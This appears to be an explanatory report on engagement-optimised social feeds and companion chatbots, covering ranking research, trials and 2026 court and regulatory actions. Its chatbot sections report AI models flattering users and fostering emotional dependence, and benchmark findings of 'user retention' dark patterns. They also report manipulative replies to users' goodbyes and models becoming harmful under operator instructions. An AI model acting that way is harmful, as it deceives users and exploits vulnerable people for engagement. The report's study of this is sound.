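Research on defaults suggests that a better way to judge a setting is to compare its default with what people choose when there is no default. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked people online whether they would become organ donors. When the form assumed that they would not, 42 percent chose to donate. When it assumed that they would, 82 percent kept that answer, although changing it took a single click. A third group had to choose without a default, and 79 percent agreed to donate. The donor default therefore matched what most people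 chose for themselves, while the non-donor default led to a donation rate about half as high.

A platform could run the same test by asking new users to choose between two feeds with the same functions, using equally prominent buttons. If 90 percent picked the engagement-ranked feed and still preferred it when asked a month later, the company would have good evidence that they were content with it. Twitter's 2 percent figure can't show this because it counts people who made no choice together with those who did.

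### Which controls pass?

| Control | Can people find it? | Do they use it? | Does it change what the system optimises for? | Does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie and advert prompts | Yes | Yes, but the layout affects the answer | No | Varies |
| Chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram, Netherlands | Yes, since January 2026 | Not published | Yes | Yes |
| "Not interested" buttons | Often not | Mostly, if they know about them | No | Partly |
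| Topic controls and resets | Varies | Not published | No | Unclear |
| Outside feeds on Bluesky | Yes | By choice | Yes, if the feed has another goal | Yes, while pinned |
| Self-set time limits | Varies | By some | No, but they limit use | If hard to override |
| Chat settings | Mostly | Not published | No | Mostly |

The Dutch feed and Bluesky's outside feeds come closest to meaningful control. The Dutch feed suits people who already follow accounts they want to read, but offers little to someone who opens Instagram to discover new things. Bluesky's outside feeds suit people willing to look for a feed and judge who runs it. Self-set limits help people who like what they see but want less of it, and feedback buttons help a persistent user get rid of a particular subject.

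Cookie banners, pay-or-consent screens and the setting that keeps chats out of training can give people some control over their data. With engagement optimisation, they only record agreement, because the company can still optimise for it whatever the user chooses.

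## Can systems be trained on what users value instead?

A company can change what its feed optimises for without waiting for users to find a setting. It can keep predicting clicks and replies while adding other predictions to the ranking score, such as whether a user would call a post worth their time. The new predictions need enough weight to change the order of posts.

### Adding a survey answer to the score

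A platform first shows a question such as "Was this worth your time?" with a small random sample of posts, and trains a survey model on the answers. The model learns to predict what a given user would say about a given post, including posts that have no answers yet. The simplest way to use the prediction is to add it to the engagement score:

new score = engagement score + w × predicted probability of a yes

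In the earlier ranking example, post B scored higher than post A (0.72 versus 0.45) because it was likely to attract more replies. Suppose the survey model predicts an 80 percent chance that the user would call post A worth their time, and a 30 percent chance for post B.

| Weight on the survey prediction (w) | Post A | Post B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.72 | B |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.84 | B |
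| 1 | 1.25 | 1.02 | A |

Post A ranks above the other post once w exceeds 0.54. A company that sets w at 0.4 can truthfully say it considers what users find worthwhile, even though the order of these two posts doesn't change.

Real survey models usually make less confident predictions than this one. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop behind *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* already used such models, and one reported that predictions typically correlated with people's answers at about 0.2. If half of all answers are yes, well-calibrated predictions with that correlation will mostly fall between 40 and 60 percent. If the model predicted 60 percent for post A and 40 percent for post B, w would have to exceed 1.35 to reverse their order.

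*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more cautious formula that Meta tested on a video feed. Videos with a predicted probability above 0.76 get a fixed boost, those below 0.38 lose points in proportion to the shortfall, and the rest keep their scores. Meta set the thresholds so that about 80 percent of boosts and about 60 percent of demotions would be correct.

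### The choice of question

Bakhshi and colleagues compared three survey questions in 18 countries, with between 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each. They tested whether adding a person's answer to Meta's behavioural data improved predictions of whether that person would return the next day. Answers to "Was this video worth your time?" left accuracy at 78 percent, and answers about whether the video matched the person's interests barely changed it. Answers about how likely people were to come back for more posts like this raised accuracy to 83 percent, so Meta built the ranking model on that question.

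"Worth your time" may be a poor question. Workshop participants called it a low bar, since people give most posts high marks on five-point scales. But the result may also mean that valuing a video is partly separate from returning for more, which is the reason to ask about value. Meta chose the question that best predicted return visits, so its survey serves retention, and someone can truthfully say they will come back for more celebrity gossip while wishing they wouldn't.

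The questions vary by company and product. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a ranking term based on how well a video matches the viewer's interests. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks users, "Are you satisfied with this video?"

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, report that Kuaishou shows its satisfaction question on about 0.5 percent of views and that people answer it less than 2 percent of the time. That is fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. In ordinary training, clicks and watch times would outweigh these answers, so Kuaishou's engineers gave the answers their own small set of weights. The main network can use these weights, but its training on behaviour cannot overwrite them. A further training step shifts the main ranking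 towards videos that people said they were satisfied with.

| Question | Live test | Change in survey answers | Change in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this video match your interests? (Facebook Reels) | Over 10 million users | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.8% | Total engagement +5.2% |
| Are you satisfied with this video? (Kuaishou) | 7 days, two parts of the service | Satisfied +0.5% and +0.9%, dissatisfied −1.1% and −0.7% | Watch time +0.5% and +0.6% |
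| Will you return for more posts like this? (Meta) | 14 days | Not reported | Sessions per user +0.03% |

None of these tests found a drop in engagement, but companies have reason to launch and publicise the changes that don't reduce it. The workshop report distinguishes between the formula that ranks posts, the tests used to decide which changes to launch, and the targets set for teams and the whole company. A survey term changes only the formula. If the company still launches only changes that keep engagement up, it will never launch a term that makes people happier by letting them leave earlier.

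All three questions also concern single videos, so they miss regret about the length of a session.

### Who answers, and how honestly?

The Knight-Georgetown Institute says platforms hesitate to use surveys to optimise feeds because answers are inconsistent, small effects are hard to detect, and frequent questions annoy people.

The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Meta's return survey appears at random, even on videos the viewer skipped, and Bakhshi and colleagues weighted the answers to match users in age, region and activity. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched for seven seconds or half the video, so its survey collects few answers about videos that people rejected at once. Weighting can't correct for differences the company doesn't record, such as whether someone was too absorbed to answer.

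Another objection is that answers reflect how people like to see themselves. If they reflected only that, a feed ranked by them should bore people. In Meta's 14-day test, people skipped slightly fewer videos, and "not interested" clicks fell by 2.6 percent, so the answers contained some information about what people wanted. However, Meta had asked about returning, which gives people less reason to flatter themselves than a question about worth.

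### Quality scores and costs that fade

A platform can also score the quality of a post without asking whether a particular user values it. Human raters or software might judge whether the post is informative, original or clickbait. The platform then raises or lowers the post's ranking score accordingly, much as it does with survey predictions.

The loss of engagement can fade or even reverse. The workshop report cites YouTube's decision to demote sensational, tabloid-like videos. After three weeks people were watching 0.5 percent less, but after three months they were watching more than a comparison group. Facebook ran the opposite test, removing several quality terms, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month this group was seeing about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years it was less active than everyone else. Companies usually test a change for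 only a week or two before deciding whether to launch it, which is too short to see either reversal.

The loss in time spent can grow over time. When Facebook tried a largely chronological feed in 2018, time spent was down by 3 percent after ten days and still falling. In a larger trial in 2020, it fell by about a fifth over three months. Dropping most engagement predictions therefore seems to reduce time spent far more than correcting them does.

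Companies can limit ranking changes to topics where engagement is a particularly poor guide to what users value. In 2021 Facebook stopped boosting political posts based on predicted comments or shares, and two other platforms at the workshop also used modified rankings for political and health content.

### Rewarding return visits and wide approval

The "System-2" recommender of Agarwal and colleagues estimates items' lasting value to the user from the timing of return visits. It ranks items by that estimate alone and ignores their moreishness, meaning how much they make the user want more. In simulations, this gave users about as much value per session as the available items allowed. Ranking by a mixture of value and moreishness did much worse when the two conflicted.

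They also point out that the best single session may not give the most value over time. Suppose one kind of content is worth 5 per session and brings a user back twice a week, while another is worth 4 but leaves the user wanting slightly more, and so brings them back three times. The weekly totals are 10 and 12, so a recommender that maximises total value would choose the second. This treats the extra visit as pure gain, which is right only if the user had no better use for that time.

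Bridging-based ranking promotes posts that people who usually disagree both like. Suppose 60 percent of left-wing users and 4 percent of right-wing users like one post, while 30 and 28 percent like another. With equal numbers on each side, the first post gets more likes on average (32 percent against 29). A simple bridging score that takes the lower of the two figures ranks the second post higher, with 28 against 4. *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users*, from the University of Copenhagen, describes an experiment in which bridging-based ranking increased agreement between liberals and conservatives in some cases. Another ranking, designed to improve a group's collective judgement, made people's factual judgements more accurate than engagement-based ranking did.

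### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Outside researchers have tested several such objectives on real feeds. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, report a trial with 9,386 people around the 2024 American presidential election. Participants installed a browser extension that altered their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings, and everyone else got one of five alternatives:

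- raising posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning
- doing the same while lowering insults and moral outrage
- replacing political posts with ones that broke party stereotypes
- replacing political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties
- adding news from 95 credible outlets.

On average, the alternatives reduced time on Facebook by 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12 seconds, but increased time on X by 19 seconds. Stray and colleagues conclude that not every platform faces a trade-off between what is good for society and what is good for business. However, the extension worked only on computers, so people switching from the X app to the website would also have raised the measured time on X.

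Political hostility fell by 0.027 SD, and the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. The researchers had registered ten outcomes in advance, so one marginal result could be luck. But the estimates for all five alternatives were in the same direction, and the earlier experiment that reordered hostile posts on X had found a similar effect. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), which reports that experiment, also found that seeing such posts immediately made people sadder and angrier.

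Users rated their experience slightly worse, by 0.038 SD on average, and their wellbeing did not change. Adding news was one of the two alternatives that clearly reduced hostility, but it also worsened user experience the most, by 0.068 SD. Ranking constructive posts higher and toxic ones lower reduced hostility almost as much without significantly worsening user experience.

Stray and colleagues suspect these effects had settled, because users usually adjust to a new ranking within about three months. A platform that changed its own objective might still get different results, because writers would have a reason to adapt their posts to the new ranking and the recommender would learn from what people did next. Luo and colleagues think this kind of learning happened after the bedtime campaign.

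### Whose values does the new objective serve?

The news result illustrates the objection that designers may replace what users want with what they think users ought to want. Less hostility between parties may be good for a country, but most people don't open Facebook to reduce it. Even a survey can hide the designer's preferences. According to the workshop report, platforms can try out wordings until they find an innocuous question whose answers justify a more controversial demotion. Former employees have claimed that Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its measures of misinformation.

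This means a company should say which goal it has added and whether that goal is meant to benefit the user or other people. Engagement ranking isn't neutral either, since someone chose to reward replies. Companies could also let users pick the values. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) turned participants' answers to a survey about their values into ranking weights, then showed them the resulting feed side by side with Twitter's engagement ranking. Designers still have to choose the list of values and decide which posts express them.

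### Do people end up happier?

Changes to ranking can improve particular experiences, but so far they have hardly affected wellbeing. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. According to the workshop report, the number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating rose by 0.5 percent. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in wellbeing between people with the new ranking and people who had kept the old one for six months.

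Such results don't rule out small benefits. Leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by only 0.06 SD, so a better ranking might plausibly add half of that. To reliably detect a 0.03 SD effect, a simple comparison would need about 17,000 people in each group, which is more than took part in the whole Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

One platform at the workshop said that "a narrow scope works". For instance, a platform can reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but raising teenagers' general wellbeing is much harder. Researchers have also described a change to YouTube's recommender aimed at the 5 percent of users who saw the most unhealthy content. Gains in a group that small could fail to show up in an average across all users.

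Companies could also collect feedback over a longer period. *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* (Stray and Hadfield, 2023) describes a project with Meta employees to adjust volunteers' Facebook feeds in response to their feedback over several months.

### Written goals for chat systems

Chat developers can write down how they want a model to behave and reward it for complying. OpenAI's Model Spec tells ChatGPT not to be sycophantic. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section on respecting users' ties to other people, which discourages replies that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is, someone we return to because they add something to our lives and not out of compulsion.

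Under the constitution, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can just write it. But if the person has said they want to improve their own skills, doing all the work for them would be a disservice. This standard is close to the reflective self in the two-selves model, and it has the same difficulty, because Claude has to guess what the person would endorse.

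A specification affects behaviour only if training or instructions enforce it. After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. In August 2025 it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent on prompts designed to provoke flattery. That October it tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations involving emotional reliance. The new version followed OpenAI's guidelines in 97 percent of them, compared with 50 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI wrote both the guidelines and the tests, so these figures show that training can change the targeted behaviour, but not that users became less dependent.

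### Benchmarks of manipulative replies

Outside benchmarks give a more independent check. DarkBench (Kran et al., 2025) uses 660 prompts to test chatbots' replies for six kinds of dark pattern. One of them, "user retention", covers attempts to make the user feel that the chatbot is a friend. Across 14 models, 48 percent of the replies contained the dark pattern under test. Sycophancy appeared in only 13 percent of the relevant replies, but Meta's Llama 3 70B showed the user-retention pattern in 97 percent. The prompts were written to bring out such behaviour, so these are not rates for ordinary use. Developers have since replaced the models, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

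Later benchmarks focus on dependence and wellbeing. INTIMA, from researchers at Hugging Face, uses 368 prompts based on how people describe their relationships with chatbots. All four models in its 2025 evaluation encouraged companionship much more often than they set boundaries. HumaneBench, also from 2025, tested models under operator instructions to disregard users' wellbeing, and roughly two-thirds became actively harmful. This matters for companion apps because a company that builds on someone else's model can write its own instructions.

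A good benchmark score is limited evidence that a chatbot won't harm its users, because most of these tests use short exchanges and dependence develops over weeks. Williams and colleagues also trained chatbots on user feedback that did well on standard tests while manipulating the few susceptible users.

### Can a company afford to give up engagement?

A company that makes its product less engaging may lose business to one that doesn't. Suppose a platform earns $10 billion a year from adverts, in proportion to the time people spend on it. A lasting 0.5 percent fall in that time would cost it $50 million a year, which it might accept to keep advertisers or users happy. A 20 percent fall would cost $2 billion. YouTube's loss from demoting tabloid-style videos was of the smaller kind and temporary. By contrast, Twitter's long-running group of users with a chronological feed saw about 38 percent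 fewer posts a day than other users.

Competing companies can therefore adopt survey terms and quality scores that pay for themselves, but they have much less room to adopt objectives that lead people to use their products less. Users could reward a company for such an objective by switching to its product. But on a social network they would have to leave their friends behind, and they may not be able to tell which company's ranking serves them better.

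Shorter conversations hurt chat companies that depend on subscriptions less than fewer return visits do. In its "Code Orange" memo, OpenAI worried that the safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, which is a sign of the pressure to keep them coming back.

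## What have courts and regulators required?

Competition discourages any one company from making its product less engaging, but the law can hold all of them to the same rule. Privacy law mostly left users to accept or refuse what a company proposed. Newer measures make companies responsible for how their products are designed. Most of these measures limit when or for how long people, mainly children, can use a product, and few change what ranking systems optimise for.

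### The European duty to reduce risk

Articles 27 and 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act give users a choice of feed, and Articles 34 and 35 make the company responsible for what happens to people who never change their settings.

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that arise from their design and use. These risks include serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing, and the assessment must consider how the recommender system influences them. Article 35 requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. These measures can include changing the recommender system.

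The Digital Services Act doesn't mention infinite scroll or specify what a feed should optimise for, so the European Commission has to argue that a particular design leaves too much risk in place. It doesn't have to prove that the design harmed a particular person. A platform can breach Article 34 just by ignoring evidence it already has.

Before making a final decision, the Commission sends the company preliminary findings. The company can then inspect the evidence and reply. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. In 2026 the Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings directly relevant to engagement optimisation.

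| Date | Service | Main objection | Change wanted in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations | "Adapting" the recommender, with no detail |
| 10 July | Facebook and Instagram | The same four features | A "less engagement-oriented" recommender |
| 6 November | TikTok | Repeated recommendation of similar videos on sensitive subjects | More weight on explicit preferences, and no reliance on viewing time |

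In the February case, the European Commission criticised TikTok for disregarding how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission also considered TikTok's time limits too easy to dismiss, which fits TikTok's own finding that its tool cut use by only a minute and a half a day. TikTok called the preliminary findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

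The July findings make similar criticisms of Meta. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta disregarded information about how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to compulsive use. The Commission wants autoplay and infinite scroll off by default. Its demand for a "less engagement-oriented" recommender goes further, but read literally, it might be met by giving user survey responses even a small weight in the ranking formula. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that the legal basis is contestable and that the announcement is largely strategic and symbolic.

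### What the "rabbit hole" findings would change

The November findings directly challenge TikTok's engagement-based recommendations. Officials told Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, that no EU regulator had done this to a large platform before, and that they knew of no earlier case anywhere. They chose to study videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. One such video may be harmless, but the Commission argues that hundreds in a row can do harm, particularly to young or vulnerable people.

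Investigators obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. They concluded that TikTok's methods of diversifying the feed did not work, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. Kaplan and colleagues' tests partly support the last point, though rejected topics returned only after the accounts had started watching them again. The Commission has kept its test methods secret so that platforms can't tailor their systems to them, but this also prevents outside researchers from checking the result.

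The European Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit preferences, stop relying on viewing time to choose recommendations, and make its controls more accessible (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). TikTok replied that the findings were "fundamentally inaccurate" and misrepresented its platform and its commitment to safety, and that it already gave users direct and intuitive control.

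This would change the ranking objective, but how much depends on where the rule applies. A platform can use viewing time to predict what someone will like, count it towards an item's score, and use it to choose between versions of the feed in A/B tests. TikTok could remove it from the score and still keep whichever version people watched longest.

Data on users' explicit preferences are also scarce, as Kuaishou found with its satisfaction surveys. TikTok could use likes, follows and chosen topics as well, but people may like a video on impulse. The findings would have the most effect if TikTok had to ask users what they wanted and show that their answers changed the feed.

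The death of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old in the United States, has drawn attention to how platforms test protections. He killed himself in February 2022 after TikTok had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. According to an internal review that Bloomberg reported and Martin describes, he belonged to a control group of about 10 percent of users from whom TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Companies normally use control groups to learn whether a protection works, but these users hadn't agreed to go without the changes. One case can't show whether the changes would have saved him.

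None of the three sets of findings appears to be final, so neither company has yet had to change its ranking because of them. Cecilia Isola, a researcher quoted by Stokel-Walker, pointed to earlier Commission cases in which this stage took a year or more.

In September 2026 the Commission also proposed the KIDS Act, which would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Officials said their TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule. The word "solely" leaves a large gap, because a platform might comply by adding one prediction of users' survey responses to its ranking formula and giving it a tiny weight.

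### American juries and a public nuisance

The United States has no general equivalent of the Digital Services Act. Individuals and states have instead sued companies under older laws about negligence, deception and nuisance.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their products had harmed her as a child. The jury awarded her $6 million, and the case went to appeal. Damages don't require a company to redesign its product, so it will change how it ranks content only if it expects enough similar verdicts to make redesign cheaper than paying.

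The day before, a Santa Fe jury had ruled against Meta in a different kind of case, in which New Mexico accused the company of misleading people about the safety of its platforms. The judge told jurors to count the people under 18 in the state who had used a platform because they were not properly informed of the risks, or who would not have used it if they had been. The jury counted 75,000 violations and applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 to each, for a total of $375 million. This verdict still concerned informed consent, since Meta could have avoided the violations by telling people the truth, without changing its product.

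In May, in the second phase of the case, Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the state's claim that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to everyone. Meta compared itself to a factory, arguing that a court may order a polluter to stop its emissions but not to close. The judge accepted the comparison but applied it against Meta. In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), he treated the platforms as the factory, posts and adverts as its products, and psychological harm and the sexual exploitation of children as the pollution. The nuisance is public because schools, hospitals and police bear some of the cost.

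The evidence included several of Meta's internal documents. One, from 2020, linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent. Another, from 2022, reported that 18.3 percent of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use. A third, from 2023, stated that "teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms". These documents are clearer evidence of what Meta's staff knew and what the ranking rewarded than of how much harm it caused.

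The judge also found that optimising for engagement was not the only way to design social media algorithms, relying on expert testimony from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist. Narayanan said Meta could ask users more often what they valued, include wellbeing goals in its ranking, and measure value over longer periods than its usual experiments cover.

On 6 August the judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to repair the harm, including $420 million for treatment and $90 million for screening and assessment. The state's expert had proposed a fifteen-year programme, but the judge shortened it because he could address only existing harm and highly probable risks. He also tried to avoid making the platforms uncompetitive or unworkable.

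The order covers design as well as money. According to PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026), it limits users under 18 to 90 hours a month and requires warnings and restrictions on AI chatbots. It sets no deadline for these measures, and Meta said it would appeal. None of these three measures changes the feed's objective. The monthly limit is also loose, since it averages three hours a day and allows nine hours a day for ten days. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called the judgment "historic" but complained to KANW (2026) that decades-old laws still limited what his office could do to protect children online.

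### Meta's settlement with the states

A larger group of states had sued Meta in federal court in 2023, and their trial began on 18 August 2026. Eight days later the two sides settled, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed a consent judgment, which turns the agreed terms into a court order. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists 51 participating attorneys general, but New Mexico's is not included.

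The judgment gives users under 18 a default limit of two hours a day and blocks their access between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must also silence notifications overnight and during school hours, remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and improve its detection of underage users. California's attorney general describes the rule on like counts as a ban, but PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) and the privacy group EPIC describe it as a default, which a teenager could presumably switch off.

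Meta has six months from 26 August to make the product changes, so many may not appear until late February 2027. An independent auditor will check compliance for five years. The auditor can take concerns to the attorneys general, which gives outsiders a better way to check Meta's assurances than they had before.

The only settlement term that directly changes the ranking will let teenagers choose a chronological feed that isn't personalised, which EPIC notes parents can make the default. The Knight-Georgetown Institute writes that the settlement leaves the algorithmic feed "largely untouched" for everyone else. Few people used Twitter's chronological setting in 2016, which suggests that few teenagers will switch if they have to look for the option themselves, though parents may switch it on for them more often.

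The two-hour limit changes what Meta gains from engagement. If a teenager would otherwise scroll for three hours, better predictions of what keeps them watching can no longer add time after the second hour. But Meta still benefits from getting someone who scrolls for forty minutes to scroll for ninety. The limit therefore removes the incentive only for the heaviest users, and the feed can remain as compelling as before until the limit is reached.

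The states also tried to keep Meta's users from moving to another app. Meta will pay up to about $17 billion over ten years, but PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* reports that about $5.3 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok. According to EPIC, those companies would have to adopt matching restrictions and make matching payments. If they accept similar terms, Meta's daily limit for teenagers will also fall to one hour, and the overnight block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

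This condition addresses two problems from the research on wellbeing: people who leave one app tend to move to others, and many would rather quit together than alone. A limit that covers all teenagers and several apps addresses both better than a setting one teenager can turn on. The condition also gives the states a financial reason to press Meta's rivals, and Meta a reason to want those rivals to agree.

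### California's feed law

California's SB 976, passed in 2024, forbids platforms to give minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The law defines this as a feed that selects or orders user-generated posts using information about the person or their device, with exceptions such as posts by accounts they follow. Platforms can therefore still show minors a chronological feed without consent.

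The law defines an "addictive" feed by the information it uses, not by what it optimises for. A platform could apparently show every child the videos that kept other people watching longest, because that ranking uses no information about the individual child. But a feed that asked a child which posts were worthwhile, and chose similar ones, would use personal information and seems to need a parent's consent. The European Commission wants TikTok to rely more on this kind of stated preference. Both approaches respond to concerns about engagement, but they can push a company in opposite directions.

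The trade association NetChoice challenged the law before it took effect. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to block the restrictions on feeds but blocked a requirement to hide like counts by default. In November Meta (2025) filed its own lawsuit, arguing that the feed restrictions violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

### Laws on companion chatbots

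Laws on chat systems have focused on disclosure, self-harm and breaks. New York's law on AI companions, which has applied since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. Operators must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and every three hours if it continues.

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but not bots that only do customer service. Operators must:

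- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might be misled
- publish and follow a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referral to crisis services
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours by default, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human
- take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit images from those minors.

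From July 2027, operators must also report annually on their crisis referrals. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

Neither law limits what a company may train or select a chatbot to maximise. An early version of SB 243 would have required operators to prevent rewards at unpredictable intervals and other features that encourage excessive engagement, but legislators removed that requirement. A reminder after three hours reaches very few people, since OpenAI's figures suggest that teenagers seldom chat for that long without stopping. Someone who confides in a companion chatbot for twenty minutes every night could become dependent on it without ever seeing the reminder.

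California's legislature passed a stricter bill, AB 1064, that same year. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably put agreement with the child ahead of accuracy or safety, or optimise engagement at the expense of its safeguards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, warning that such broad restrictions could end up banning the products for minors.

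The test would also have been difficult to apply. Almost any chatbot could foreseeably flatter a child, since even models trained against sycophancy still flatter users occasionally. A narrower rule could forbid companies from using return visits or conversation length to choose between versions of a companion chatbot for children. Regulators could check compliance from internal test records without judging every reply.

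In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would prohibit providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact or induce dependence, and from obstructing users who want to leave. The rule against obstruction would cover the manipulative replies to users' goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. The rule on design goals is harder to enforce, because a company can choose between versions of its product by how many users return without writing down dependence as a goal.

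Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that distort people's behaviour through deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban also covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age or disability. A chatbot that singled out dependent users and encouraged them to harm themselves might well be prohibited. One that kept people chatting for an extra minute by hinting that it had more to say probably would not be, because the harm is too small.

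In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's operator, to explain how they measured their companion chatbots' effects on children and how they made money from engagement. Such orders can reveal what a company optimises for, but they don't require it to change anything.

### Is a ranking formula speech?

American companies argue that selecting and ordering posts is a kind of editing, which the First Amendment protects. The Supreme Court partly agreed in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), treating a platform's feed as expression when the platform applies its own content standards. But it did not decide whether the same is true of feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users behave online.

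Engagement ranking is difficult to place under this test. X's formula adds up predicted reactions without a rule about which opinions deserve attention, but the company also removes posts for violence and spam. A feed can therefore combine editorial judgements with automatic responses to users' behaviour. The Ninth Circuit concluded that the answer depends on how each platform works, which is one reason it would not block California's feed restrictions for all of NetChoice's members. It treated like counts differently because a rule against showing them restricts particular content. Meta later accepted limits on like counts in its settlement, so states can sometimes use settlements to obtain restrictions that they can't impose by statute.

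Companies also rely on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court held that the law did not protect Meta, because the state's claim concerned the platform's design and not anyone's posts. It followed similar reasoning from Nevada's Supreme Court and other courts. The distinction between design and posts is clearest for notifications and autoplay, which work the same way whatever the content, and less clear for ranking, because a recommendation harms someone mainly through the posts it selects.

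A company that argues that its ranking is speech may strengthen its First Amendment defence but weaken its claim to immunity under Section 230, which protects companies only from liability for other people's content. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case about a ten-year-old who died after TikTok recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video, a federal appeals court held that the recommendations were TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not cover them.

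The question is less settled for chatbots, which write the words themselves. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a lawsuit over the death of a boy who had used Character.AI, and said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. A rule dictating what a companion chatbot may say would raise harder constitutional questions than one about reminders or training data.

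### How much proof of harm does the law need?

Companies also argue that the evidence doesn't establish their products cause mental illness. Researchers disagree about this, especially for younger teenagers. Courts can still reach a decision because different laws require different amounts of proof.

Under New Mexico's public nuisance law, Meta had to be a substantial contributor to the harm, but not its only cause. Zachary Ward, a statistical expert, estimated from a 2023 survey that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 in the state had at least one mental health problem that they would not have had without social media. By his estimate, these children made up 21 percent of those with mental health problems. The judge found the analysis reasonable. Meta's experts said that studies did not definitively establish causation, but the judge considered their approach too restrictive.

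The estimate is uncertain because depression may also lead to heavier use. Suppose 40 of 100 heavy users and 30 of 100 light users have symptoms of depression. If heavy use caused the whole difference, it would account for 10 of the 70 cases, or 14 percent. But if five of those ten teenagers were already depressed and scrolled more as a result, the share would be 7 percent. Ward adjusted for other factors recorded in the survey, but a survey taken at one time can't fully separate these explanations. When Allcott and colleagues made similar adjustments to their own participants' data, the results did not match those of their experiment.

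The judge concluded, independently of these percentages, that features which display popularity and encourage use at all hours would very probably increase anxiety, depression and loss of sleep. He also gave weight to testimony from teachers and doctors who saw the effects of Instagram in particular. Their testimony is good evidence of disruption in schools, but they could not observe how the same children would have fared without the app.

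A law that restricts speech because of its content faces a much stricter standard. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the studies showed correlation, not causation. If courts treat engagement ranking as fully protected speech, the evidence that persuaded the New Mexico judge might not be enough to uphold a feed law. The European Commission instead has to show that a company failed to assess or reduce a risk.

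### Age checks and protection only for minors

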